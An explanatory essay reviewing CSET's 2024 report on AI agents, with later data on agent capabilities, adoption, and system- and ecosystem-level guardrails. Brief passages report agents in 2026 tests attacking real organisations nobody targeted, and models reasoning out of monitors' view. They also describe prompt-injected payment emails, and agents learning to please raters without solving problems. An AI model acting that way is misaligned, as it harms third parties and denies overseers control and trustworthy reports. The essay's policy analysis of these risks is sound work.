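# CSET's 2024 report on preparing for AI agents, "Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World"

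## What is the report, and what does it mean by an AI agent?

*Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, by Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, is a policy report on AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by planning and taking actions themselves, rather than only giving advice as a chatbot would. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the report in October 2024. CSET is a research organisation founded in January 2019 that studies how emerging technologies affect security and aims to give policymakers analysis they can use. Companies were promising to turn chatbots into personal assistants and virtual employees, and Toner and colleagues wanted officials to start considering early what such systems might do to society and which guardrails would help. They use "guardrail" to mean a technical or legal measure that limits harm from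 agents or supports good uses.

The report draws on a workshop that CSET held in May 2024. Five CSET staff members, Helen Toner, John Bansemer, Kyle Crichton, Matt Burtell and Thomas Woodside, organised the workshop and wrote the report with thirteen other people. Five of the eighteen authors work on law, including Rebecca Crootof of the University of Richmond and Noam Kolt of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Chris Painter is head of policy at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. Kathleen Fisher directed an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and Samrat Chatterjee is chief data scientist at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. The report lists only one author, Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, as working for an AI company.

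The report is a synthesis of discussion. Its only experiment was an informal trial of one product during the workshop, and it includes no vote or tally of opinion, so a reader usually cannot tell whether two participants or all of them supported a given point. It occasionally mentions a disagreement, such as one between two of the authors over agency law.

The report offers little that a congressional aide could put in a bill. On its page for the report, CSET suggests three "valuable steps": better measurement of agents' capabilities and effects, more thought about how technical guardrails can serve several aims at once, and analysis of where existing legal doctrines need adjusting. CSET doesn't specify an agency, a budget or a date for any of them. By contrast, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Agents*, from May 2025, makes firm proposals. It calls for a qualified professional to approve any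 action an agent recommends that could endanger life, move large sums or alter critical infrastructure, and for federal agencies to publish yearly reports on job losses and wages.

Toner and colleagues explain their restraint by saying they could not tell whether agents would improve and spread quickly or remain "research curiosities" for years. They therefore advise policies that can cope with a wide range of outcomes. Partnership on AI's *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* later gave much the same reason for preferring testbeds and evidence gathering to prescriptive rules. Uncertainty is a fair reason for not drafting rules on human approval in 2024, but a weaker excuse for vagueness about measurement. Measurement matters most when nobody knows what is coming, and some agency would have to take it on and pay for it.

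### From a language model to an agent

Most current agents are built around a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. On its own, an LLM only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a web page or send an email. Agents do these things through scaffolding, usually a fairly simple program that connects the model to the outside world. Scaffolding automatically writes prompts for the model and converts its output into a form that a browser or code interpreter can execute.

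Toner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent, in a single instruction, to think up a startup, make slides to pitch it, and email them to five investors who might be interested.

1. The scaffolding puts the instruction into a prompt, together with a description of the tools available.
2. The model produces a plan and a first action, say a web search for similar companies. At this point both are only text.
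3. The scaffolding picks the action out of that text, runs the search and pastes the results into the next prompt.
4. The model adjusts the plan and produces another action, perhaps code that generates the slides. The scaffolding runs the code and returns either a file or an error message.
5. The cycle repeats through finding investors, writing to them and attaching the deck, until the agent reaches the goal or gets stuck.

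In 2023, open-source projects such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI built agents this way, but the agents got stuck far more often than they finished their tasks. Toner and colleagues still see an important lesson in these projects, which is that the gap between producing text and taking action may be much smaller than people had assumed.

LLMs were not designed to be agents, and developers seldom explain why they use them that way. The report speculates that it is because LLMs already have several capabilities an agent needs. They have broad information about the world, take instructions in ordinary language, can draft plans for open-ended goals, and can work through email and web pages, as office workers do.

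On this account, the agent is the model and the scaffolding together, so the same LLM can be a chatbot in one product and an agent in another, depending on what a developer attaches to it. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a December 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes developers making a model more agentic piece by piece: prompting it to reason in steps helps with strategy, letting it run code helps it work independently, and giving it a browser helps it adapt.

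### The four characteristics

Toner and colleagues list four characteristics of AI agents, each a matter of degree, and call a system more "agentic" the more it has of them. They don't set a point at which a chatbot becomes an agent, which is hard to do if a developer can add agency in pieces.

- *Goal complexity.* More agentic systems pursue complex, longer-term goals, or a variety of different goals. Less agentic ones carry out individual tasks that someone has defined more explicitly.
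- *Environment complexity.* More agentic systems operate effectively in open-ended settings, where there are more possible states and actions and it is harder to model what will happen next. Less agentic ones cope only with simple, predictable settings.
- *Independent planning and adaptation.* More agentic systems generate their own plan and change it as circumstances change. Less agentic ones follow step-by-step instructions fixed in advance.
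- *Direct action.* More agentic systems act in their environment themselves, whether that environment is real or virtual. Less agentic ones give a human user information or recommendations to act on.

The report applies the list to three series of examples. The first compares game-playing programs. A 1990s chess engine such as Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ranks below a program that plays several Atari games, which in turn ranks below one that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. The ranking rises mostly because the goals and environments become more complex. The chess engine also ranks lower on planning because its designers gave it a database of openings and endgames, which left it less to work out during play. All three programs rank as moderate on direct action because they make their moves without human help, but only inside a sandbox.

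Hacking systems differ mainly in how much they do themselves. A chatbot that suggests tactics and writes snippets of code scores low on direct action because a person decides what to do with its output. A system that wins a "Capture the Flag" contest, a staged hacking competition, does the work itself, but the simplified setting lowers its scores for goal, environment and direct action. A system that plans and carries out a real intrusion from one high-level instruction scores high on all four.

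The business series begins with a personal assistant that books flights and schedules meetings. It rates fairly high on direct action but only moderately on planning and goals. Its rating for environment depends on whether it works through a few dedicated channels or uses the open internet. An agent that ran a factory, setting production schedules and managing stock, would score higher on everything except direct action. At the top is a hypothetical "CEO-AI" that sets a company's objectives, allocates its resources and negotiates with suppliers. The report's notes mention a similar test from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which a system is given $100,000 to see whether it can make $1 million on a retail web platform.

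Ranking systems by how agentic they are is easy within a series but breaks down across series, because the characteristics have no weights. A StarCraft II program plans well in a very complicated environment but affects nothing outside the game, while a meeting scheduler plans modestly but sends emails to real people. The list provides no way to decide which is more agentic. The total hardly matters for a policymaker, though, because the score on direct action is a better guide to who could get hurt.

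Little of the list is new, and Toner and colleagues credit three earlier works. The report shares some contributors with these works. Cullen O'Keefe co-wrote both the report and the OpenAI white paper, and Alan Chan, who took part in the workshop, is the first author of the oldest work, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023). That paper had already treated agency as a matter of degree and named four characteristics of its own. The lists correspond roughly as follows.

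| Toner and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal complexity | Goal complexity | Goal-directedness; long-term planning |
| Environment complexity | Environmental complexity | No counterpart |
| Independent planning and adaptation | Adaptability | Underspecification (reaching a goal without instructions on how) |
| Direct action | Independent execution | Directness of impact |

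Most of the wording of the report's definition of an agent comes from the OpenAI paper, but its idea of direct action is closer to that of Chan and colleagues. They also explain why one measure would not be enough to identify an agent. They count many factory robots as autonomous because they run for long stretches without an operator, but not as agents, because they work in one building and affect only the product in front of them.

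The third work, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Gabriel and colleagues, contributed less to the list itself than to the approach behind it. Its chapter on definitions describes an AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface that plans and executes sequences of actions on a user's behalf and in line with the user's expectations. This definition was chosen for its usefulness in ethical and political debate, leaving aside what the word "really" means. Toner and colleagues similarly say that they are describing a loose category of systems under development and leaving aside the philosophy of agency.

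Toner and colleagues also raise a case that is hard to fit to their list, a bot that manages a shop's stock and can act only online. Without any robotic parts, it can still move things in the physical world by hiring people through job platforms and ordering goods to a street address. Chan and colleagues ask whether a system's effects reach the world without a human in between, so by their wording the bot scores low on direct action for whatever the hired workers do. By the CSET wording it scores high, because less agentic systems leave the decision to a user, and here the user decides nothing after setting the goal. The CSET answer seems better, because someone who takes a chatbot's advice can judge the whole plan, while a courier sees only one delivery. But a courier can still refuse or ask an awkward question, and Toner and colleagues' definition of the characteristic doesn't account for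 that remaining human check.

A later scheme, in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), does cover this case. It sorts environments into simulated, mediated and physical ones. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through human intermediaries. For the same degree of influence, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent one level lower there than in a physical environment. The right size for that reduction would depend on how much the hired people know about what they are helping to do.

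### A scale or a threshold?

Treating agency as a matter of degree suits a technology that developers extend one tool at a time, and it also suits some kinds of law. In *AI Agents & Liability*, Dunlop, Pan and colleagues argue that lawyers don't need to identify the point at which a system becomes an agent. They say lawyers can already use a system's properties to connect technical research to the harms a developer should foresee and the precautions it could reasonably take.

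A loose definition is harder to use in a statute. If a law obliges companies to register their agents or log what the agents do, each company needs to know whether the law covers its product, and calling the product "fairly agentic" does not settle that. Loose definitions also cause problems for buyers. *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, collects contradictory definitions from industry. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey suggests that anyone who has used a customer service chatbot has met a rudimentary agent. *Lost in Definition* warns that a defence department asking for "agentic capabilities" could therefore receive a glorified chatbot, or a system with more autonomy than the department realised. The brief calls for the government to write the definition, but it proposes a set of questions for classifying each system, such as what the system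 may start without approval and who answers for it. This is closer to CSET's approach than the brief's complaint suggests.

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) recounts that British law on automated vehicles starts from graded levels of driving automation and changes the legal position of the person in the car once the vehicle can drive itself. A legal threshold like this requires levels, but CSET's characteristics of AI agents run from less to more without defined levels in between.

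Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can change its environment, and what kind of environment it is), goal complexity and generality, which gives each agent a profile instead of a single score. They adapt the autonomy scale from the one for vehicles. A Waymo driverless car gets 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but 2 for generality because it only drives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, gets 4 for goal complexity and 3 for the other properties when it has tools. Separating generality from goal complexity improves on the CSET list, which puts "a variety of different goals" under the same heading as difficult ones. A regulator could also attach duties to the levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest periodic review for an agent at autonomy level 1 and continuous monitoring, with a means of override, at level 4. The grades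 are still based on their own judgement, and they describe the efficacy scores as heuristics and ask for work on proper measurement.

*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* (2025) contains a compromise, with minimum requirements for calling a system an agent and a spectrum for describing it. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, show what a minimum can look like in practice. Kolt, one of the CSET authors, is a senior author here too. To enter their catalogue a system had to pass four tests of agency, and falling short on any one excluded it:

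- it works with at least intermediate autonomy;
- it can reliably make three or more tool calls (requests to run a search, a program and so on) by itself, from a high-level instruction;
- it has write access to a computer and chooses its own tools;
- it copes with vague instructions and new tasks.

These criteria, along with tests for a product's importance and availability, narrowed the compilers' list from 95 candidates to 30 systems. A workable threshold is therefore possible, but this one would be poorly suited to law. Many harmless products would meet the requirement of three tool calls. The compilers also excluded agents confined to one domain, because they wanted products with the broadest impact. That rule would leave out an agent that only broke into computer networks, which a legislator worried about cyberattacks would most want to cover.

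Researchers have still not agreed on a list of attributes. *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, a July 2026 survey of 21 scholarly works, records attributes that vary from author to author. One is "temporal coherence", a term that one researcher coined in 2025 for an agent's capacity to remember.

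## How did the report expect agents to develop, and what has happened since?

During the May 2024 workshop, the organisers asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, D.C. It reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. In earlier tries, it had once found the right book but chosen the wrong branch, and once got both right. Toner and colleagues don't name the product, and a few tries can't establish a success rate. Still, the task was no harder than those in promotional videos of the time, in which agents ordered a burger or added a sales lead to a database. Toner and colleagues concluded that agents were "not particularly useful today" and probably wouldn't spread widely without further advances.

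### Why long tasks defeated early agents

Toner and colleagues trace the problem to compounding error. An agent can fail at any step, so it is more likely to fail at a task with more steps. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the agent completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ.

- With 95% reliability per step, it completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time.
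- With 99% reliability, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time.
- With 99.9% reliability, it completes the same 100-step task about 90% of the time.

If an agent completes each step with probability *p*, it has even odds of finishing a task of roughly 0.69/(1 − *p*) steps. This comes to about 14 steps at 95% reliability, 69 at 99% and 690 at 99.9%. Cutting the failure rate to a tenth therefore gives the agent the same odds on a task ten times longer, though the improvement would be hard to notice on any single step.

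The formula assumes that one mistake ruins the task, which is too pessimistic for an agent that can notice and fix its mistakes. Suppose an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time catches four in five of its errors and retries the step once. Its reliability per step rises to 98.8%, and its chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 36% to 79%. But the agent needs some sign that it has gone wrong, and the mistake has to be reversible. An agent writing code gets an error message if the program won't compile, but an agent that makes a library reservation at the wrong branch gets the same confirmation it would get for the right one.

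METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) supports the report's diagnosis. Agents often seemed to have the skill for each step but struggled to carry out many steps in sequence. Much of their improvement up to that point came from becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes.

### How quickly have agents improved?

Toner and colleagues left four questions open: how fast agents would improve, whether they would be general-purpose or specialised, which uses would succeed first, and who would build and sell them. They gave no expected rate of progress, but observed that recent gains had come mostly from better underlying models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. Developers were also working on scaffolding, reasoning and training methods for agents.

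The best-known measure of that rate is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human takes to do it, that an agent can complete with a given probability. METR calculates it in three steps.

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, *t*. For some it has to rely on estimates.
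2. The agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is *P*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ), where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon for 80% success is *h* × 4^(−1/*b*), or a quarter of *h* if *b* is 1. A two-hour horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the agent takes, since agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

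| Model | When METR reported it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

METR enlarged its set of tasks during this period, so the rows are not perfectly comparable, but that change can't fully account for a fourteenfold rise in under a year. The rise surprised people who follow the field closely. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, that guess already looked much too low, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

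The exact figures are less reliable than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving METR few failures to judge its limits by. Understanding AI quoted METR's David Rein insisting that warnings about noise in the estimate were meant literally. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

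Two outside analyses test METR's method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, rising by 28% to 47% when failed human attempts were counted. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some of the early growth on METR's chart was easier than it looks.

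GPT-5's results also show a limit of the compounding-error formula. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every step carried the same independent risk of error, results would vary between attempts on nearly all of these tasks. Many failures seem to come from something particular the agent can't do, which more attempts won't fix.

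In November 2026, METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

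Agents' time horizons are also far longer on benchmarks than on everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use agents. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. That comparison uses the best model available. When the models are matched, the gap shrinks to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Part of the remaining gap may arise because employees give agents vague jobs, and perhaps some impossible ones, whereas METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. But an employer deciding what to delegate also has to deal with vague jobs, so the shorter horizon is probably the better guide for that decision.

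### General or specialised, and which uses first?

The report leaned towards expecting specialised agents in the short term, because an unreliable system does better with a few goals in a confined setting. Toner and colleagues expected early adoption in software engineering, cybersecurity and customer support, because developers can train an agent more easily in fields where they quickly find out whether it did well. They also thought companies would start in lightly regulated fields and developers would favour large industries.

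Experience in software development has borne out the argument about feedback. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described porting Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, to the programming language Rust in 11 days, as the only engineer supervising Claude. At 99.9% reliability per step, an agent that couldn't repair its mistakes would have almost no chance of finishing a job that size. However, porting is unusually well suited to agents, because the original program shows what the new one should do and the job divides into pieces, so the agent doesn't have to make one long series of decisions without an error.

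Mathematics, which the report didn't mention, fits the same pattern. Newsroom America attributes the gains in both coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results and works best when a computer can check them. A computer can't check the choice of a research direction in this way, and METR still finds models weak at it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company restricted work on its Astra model because of preliminary evidence that the model's cyber capabilities might be "critical". That is evidence of ability more than of adoption, but it is consistent with CSET's choice of cybersecurity as a field.

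Customer support was a less convincing example from the start. Customers can rate a conversation within minutes, but they may give a high rating to an answer that proves wrong a week later. An agent trained on such ratings could learn to please people without solving their problems.

General-purpose agents arrived sooner than the report's short-term guess implied. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and on December 2 opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta sells a rival called Muse. Developers don't have to choose strictly between general and specialised agents, because they can build a coding agent and a personal assistant on the same general model.

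### Who builds and sells agents?

Toner and colleagues described three possible market structures for agents built on LLMs. A few LLM companies might sell agents they developed entirely in-house, or other firms might build agents on top of those companies' models. If the leading companies lost their advantage, people might instead use freely available agents. Toner and colleagues don't choose among the three, but they point out that each would distribute power and responsibility differently.

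OpenAI's and Meta's consumer agents fit the in-house structure. Freely available models have nonetheless stayed close behind. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, trailed the best public closed models by about three months on benchmark scores. The gap varies by skill, and Epoch AI, a research group, put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

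For policy, the time downloadable models take to catch up matters more than the market shares. A government can ask OpenAI or Meta to monitor an agent or shut it down, but no provider can do either to a model running on someone else's computer. A safeguard that relies on the provider's cooperation may therefore cover a new capability for only a few months before a downloadable model has it too.

### The figures the report asked for

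Laboratory tests show what an agent can do, but not how many people use it or what happens to their jobs. Toner and colleagues therefore proposed collecting ecosystem-level data. They compared this to environmental monitoring, which involves testing rivers and air for pollutants as well as asking factories what they release. They listed five kinds of data: labour effects, adoption, agents' share of web traffic, usage, and the automation of AI research inside companies.

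None of the available figures on jobs isolates the effect of agents. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs*. They attribute the gap to hires that employers never made, and they name AI as a possible cause. The estimate depends on the pre-pandemic trend being the right comparison. White-collar employment has also been falling since April 2023. More than a year after that, the agent at the workshop still failed to reserve a library book, so agents can't have started the decline. CSET's report suggested tracking layoffs and workforce reductions, but layoff counts would miss jobs that employers never filled.

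**Adoption.** Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts in six weeks, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. This is Meta's own count of accounts, and it doesn't show how many people use Muse daily and how many tried it once. The surveys of consumers and businesses that the report recommended could measure this.

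**Web traffic** may be the hardest of the five to measure well. Toner and colleagues wanted it measured only "to the extent that" observers can tell agents from people online. An agent that works through its user's own browser and accounts can look much like the user, so counting only bots that identify themselves would miss many of the agents of most interest. Counting all automated traffic would include too much, such as search-engine crawlers that don't pursue any user's goal.

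The report expressed hope that developers would release anonymised usage totals. OpenAI has done something close to this for its own researchers, sorting their agents' output by type of work. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January 2026. By August, the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring training runs had also grown notably, while high-level planning remained a tiny share. AI researchers are not typical users, so the breakdown is a poor guide to what agents do elsewhere.

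**Automation of AI research.** The report singled this out as a potentially very disruptive use of agents, and it now has the most detailed figures of the five. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as one workday. By October the average was 5.7 per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* warns that this measures running time, not the equivalent of human work. Eight hours of running time counts as a full workday even if the agent makes no progress.

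Success rates are more informative. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, the share of delegated tasks its agents completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23% to 46% for tasks worth two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% for tasks worth four to eight hours. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks also changed, so part of the increase may have come from researchers learning what to delegate. Success also varies widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

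Anthropic uses a different measure. It estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude itself provided some of the ratings used in the estimate.

The closest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier pace. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current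 speed-up. Readers can't check that reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the overall pace of AI progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Progress comes from computing power for training as well as from better algorithms, so doubling it requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive, and Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which is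 close to Cotra's figure, but people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them.

### Should evidence come before rules?

Partnership on AI wants governments to gather evidence before they write prescriptive rules, partly through sandboxes, where developers try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. The past two years give this approach some support. A legislator who had watched the library test might reasonably have written a law for clumsy assistants that needed help with every task, and the law would have been out of date by the time anyone had to comply.

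The same speed is also the main argument against waiting. Partnership on AI reasoned that problems with reliability and security had held back adoption, which gave policymakers time to prepare. Muse gained ten million accounts in six weeks, which suggests that much of that time is gone. Waiting to observe agents in use also means that people are harmed when something goes wrong, and the report warns that, without realistic test environments, people will discover many risks only through agents' actions in the real world. Sandboxes would help with accidents that a test can reproduce, but they can't show what happens to hiring when millions of people use agents at once.

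Evidence can arrive late even when a company cooperates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July 15 models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The review was published on November 5, sixteen weeks after the date of the models. Newsroom America reports that METR's horizon, a measure of how long a task agents can complete, doubles every four months, so agents could have become capable of tasks nearly twice as long in the meantime.

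A rule requiring companies to report what they already measure would avoid most of this dilemma, because legislators could write it without predicting what agents will do. OpenAI supports a version of this rule that would require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. Full publication has a real drawback, though, and Anthropic defended its redactions as a way to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. A regulator with confidential access could see the redacted evidence without giving it to competitors. It could also agree with companies in advance on what they must do when a model crosses a threshold, so that acting on the evidence wouldn't require a new law.

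## What harms did the report foresee, and how well do its technical safeguards hold up?

Toner and colleagues expected agents mostly to worsen problems that AI already causes. They thought new risks would come from agents' ability to act without human involvement and to form relationships with their users. They list seven concerns as examples, including job losses and the difficulty of deciding who is responsible for harm.

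- *Accidents.* A system with many interacting parts can fail in ways nobody intended, and an agent adds connections to payment services, company processes and other outside systems. Current agents also rely on deep learning, in which behaviour comes from enormous numbers of learned parameters, with no rules written by a programmer. A developer may be unable to guarantee what an agent will do or explain afterwards why it did it.
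- *Misuse.* Agents can automate schemes that criminals now run by hand. A less skilled person could carry out a cyberattack, and a skilled one could leave defenders even less time to react. The report's notes leave open whether AI will help attackers more than defenders.
- *Privacy.* A personal assistant becomes more useful as it learns about its user, and its provider may be able to sell what it learns. Users who want the assistant to remember them have less reason to clear old data. If the provider can read that data, so can police with a warrant, hackers who get into its servers and perhaps anyone willing to pay.
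- *Dependence.* People who stop doing a task may lose the skill and come to rely on the agent, and so on the company behind it. Websites already nudge people into subscriptions they don't want. An agent could do the same in private conversation, where outsiders would struggle to notice.
- *Collusion.* Regulators were already worried about simple pricing programs that interact in ways that amount to illegal price-fixing. More capable agents might coordinate in more ways, through channels that people can't easily observe.

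Accidents and misuse have proved harder to separate than the list implies. In several tests in the summer of 2026, agents attacked real organisations that nobody had meant them to attack. The attacks looked like misuse, but no malicious person was behind them. The report comes closest to this case in its passage on responsibility, which describes a hypothetical agent pursuing its user's goal in a way the user couldn't foresee.

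### Three places to put a safeguard

Toner and colleagues divide technical guardrails into three layers. The model layer is the trained model, the system layer is the scaffolding and other software around it, and the ecosystem layer is the outside services the agent interacts with. Suppose a scammer's email tells an agent to send money. Better training might make the model less likely to comply. The software around the model could hold any payment above $100 until the user approves it, and the bank could reject a payment from an agent that can't prove its authority.

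The workshop concentrated on the system and ecosystem layers. The model layer had received plenty of attention elsewhere, and work on it so far seemed only to make bad behaviour less likely. A payment limit in software blocks a transfer over the limit however persuasive the email requesting it is, provided the agent can't get around the software. Toner and colleagues were interested in the ecosystem because the companies that build and sell agents aren't the main ones shaping it. A bank can therefore apply its checks even to an agent built on a downloadable model, which no AI company can monitor.

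### The safeguards, by purpose

The report groups its guardrails under visibility, control, trustworthiness, and security and privacy. It names support for innovation as another possible objective but suggests no technical guardrail for it.

**Visibility** means being able to find out who is using agents, where, how and why. The simplest measure would require agents to disclose that they are AI systems. A more ambitious one would give each agent a unique identifier linked to a record of its maker, operator and purpose, though someone would first have to decide whether copies of one assistant count as one agent or many. Real-time monitors could check for rule violations, large payments or unusual computing use, and raise an alarm or intervene. Agents are too fast and numerous for people to monitor unaided, but using AI to do it makes the monitoring harder to understand. The company running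 the agent or the services it uses could also keep activity logs, which would let investigators reconstruct events later.

**Control** requires a way to stop an agent, but stopping one halfway can do damage. An agent that has cancelled a customer's flight but not yet booked the replacement shouldn't simply halt. The report suggests that it return to an earlier state, enter a fail-safe mode or ask the user what to do. It also recommends an undo function where possible, and that agents recognise irreversible steps and ask for approval before taking them. Access control would let a service check that an agent is what it claims to be, acts for the person it names and has that person's authority for the action. At a minimum, the agent could log in as its user. Toner and colleagues hoped for more secure methods, because software can easily handle cryptographic credentials that people find awkward.

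**Trustworthiness**, in the report's sense, is the expectation that an agent will act as its user intends. Human review helps only if the reviewer gets timely information, can understand and act on it, and has the power to intervene. Explanations of an agent's behaviour would also help, but researchers still can't reliably see why a model does what it does. Reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works is a partial substitute. However, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes written reasoning a weaker basis for oversight. CSET's report also recommends integration testing, in which developers run an agent with its actual tools in a realistic setting to find failures that arise when the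 parts interact.

For **security and privacy**, the report suggests that developers start with ordinary secure coding and test their agents with hostile input from users, web pages and other parties the agent meets. An agent should check with its user before following instructions from anyone else. To protect privacy, developers should store less data, keep it on the user's device where practical and encrypt what remains. They should also encrypt the model's weights, the learned parameters a thief would need to copy the model.

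### A log that helps investigators and exposes the user

Some of these measures conflict with each other or make agents less useful. People delegate a task partly to stop paying attention to it, so constant human review makes an agent less useful. An agent that keeps less data is less able to adapt to its user. Logs create a more difficult conflict because they make an agent's actions more visible but can reduce privacy.

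Suppose an agent with access to its user's email and bank account pays a forged invoice for $4,000. An investigator wants to know whether the user ordered the payment, a hidden instruction in the email misled the agent, or the agent misread the invoice. A list of actions would show only that the agent opened an email and then made a payment, which fits all three explanations. To tell them apart, the investigator needs the user's instruction and the text of the email. A log with that much detail also contains private correspondence and bank details, which a hacker who breaks into the provider's servers can read.

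Keeping the log on the user's device protects it from the provider, but the user can then lose or delete it. The provider could instead keep the list of actions and store the contents encrypted, with a key that only the user holds. Investigators would then need the user to hand over the key, which a victim of fraud would do but a fraudster wouldn't. Deleting the contents after a few weeks would limit the exposure, but investigators would lose the evidence if a problem took longer to surface.

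Toner and colleagues leave open for further research what to log and who should see it. As an example of a partial compromise, they cite how platforms detect known images of child abuse. Software compares a digital fingerprint of each photo with a database, so nobody has to look at the photo, although the platform still needs an unencrypted copy. This method would transfer poorly to agents because it finds only images already in the database, and an agent may fail in a way nobody has recorded before.

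### When a test reached the real world

Many evaluations grade a model's output in isolation. Toner and colleagues thought this wasn't enough for agents, whose risks depend on what they do to other systems. They therefore warned that without realistic test environments, failures would first appear in the real world.

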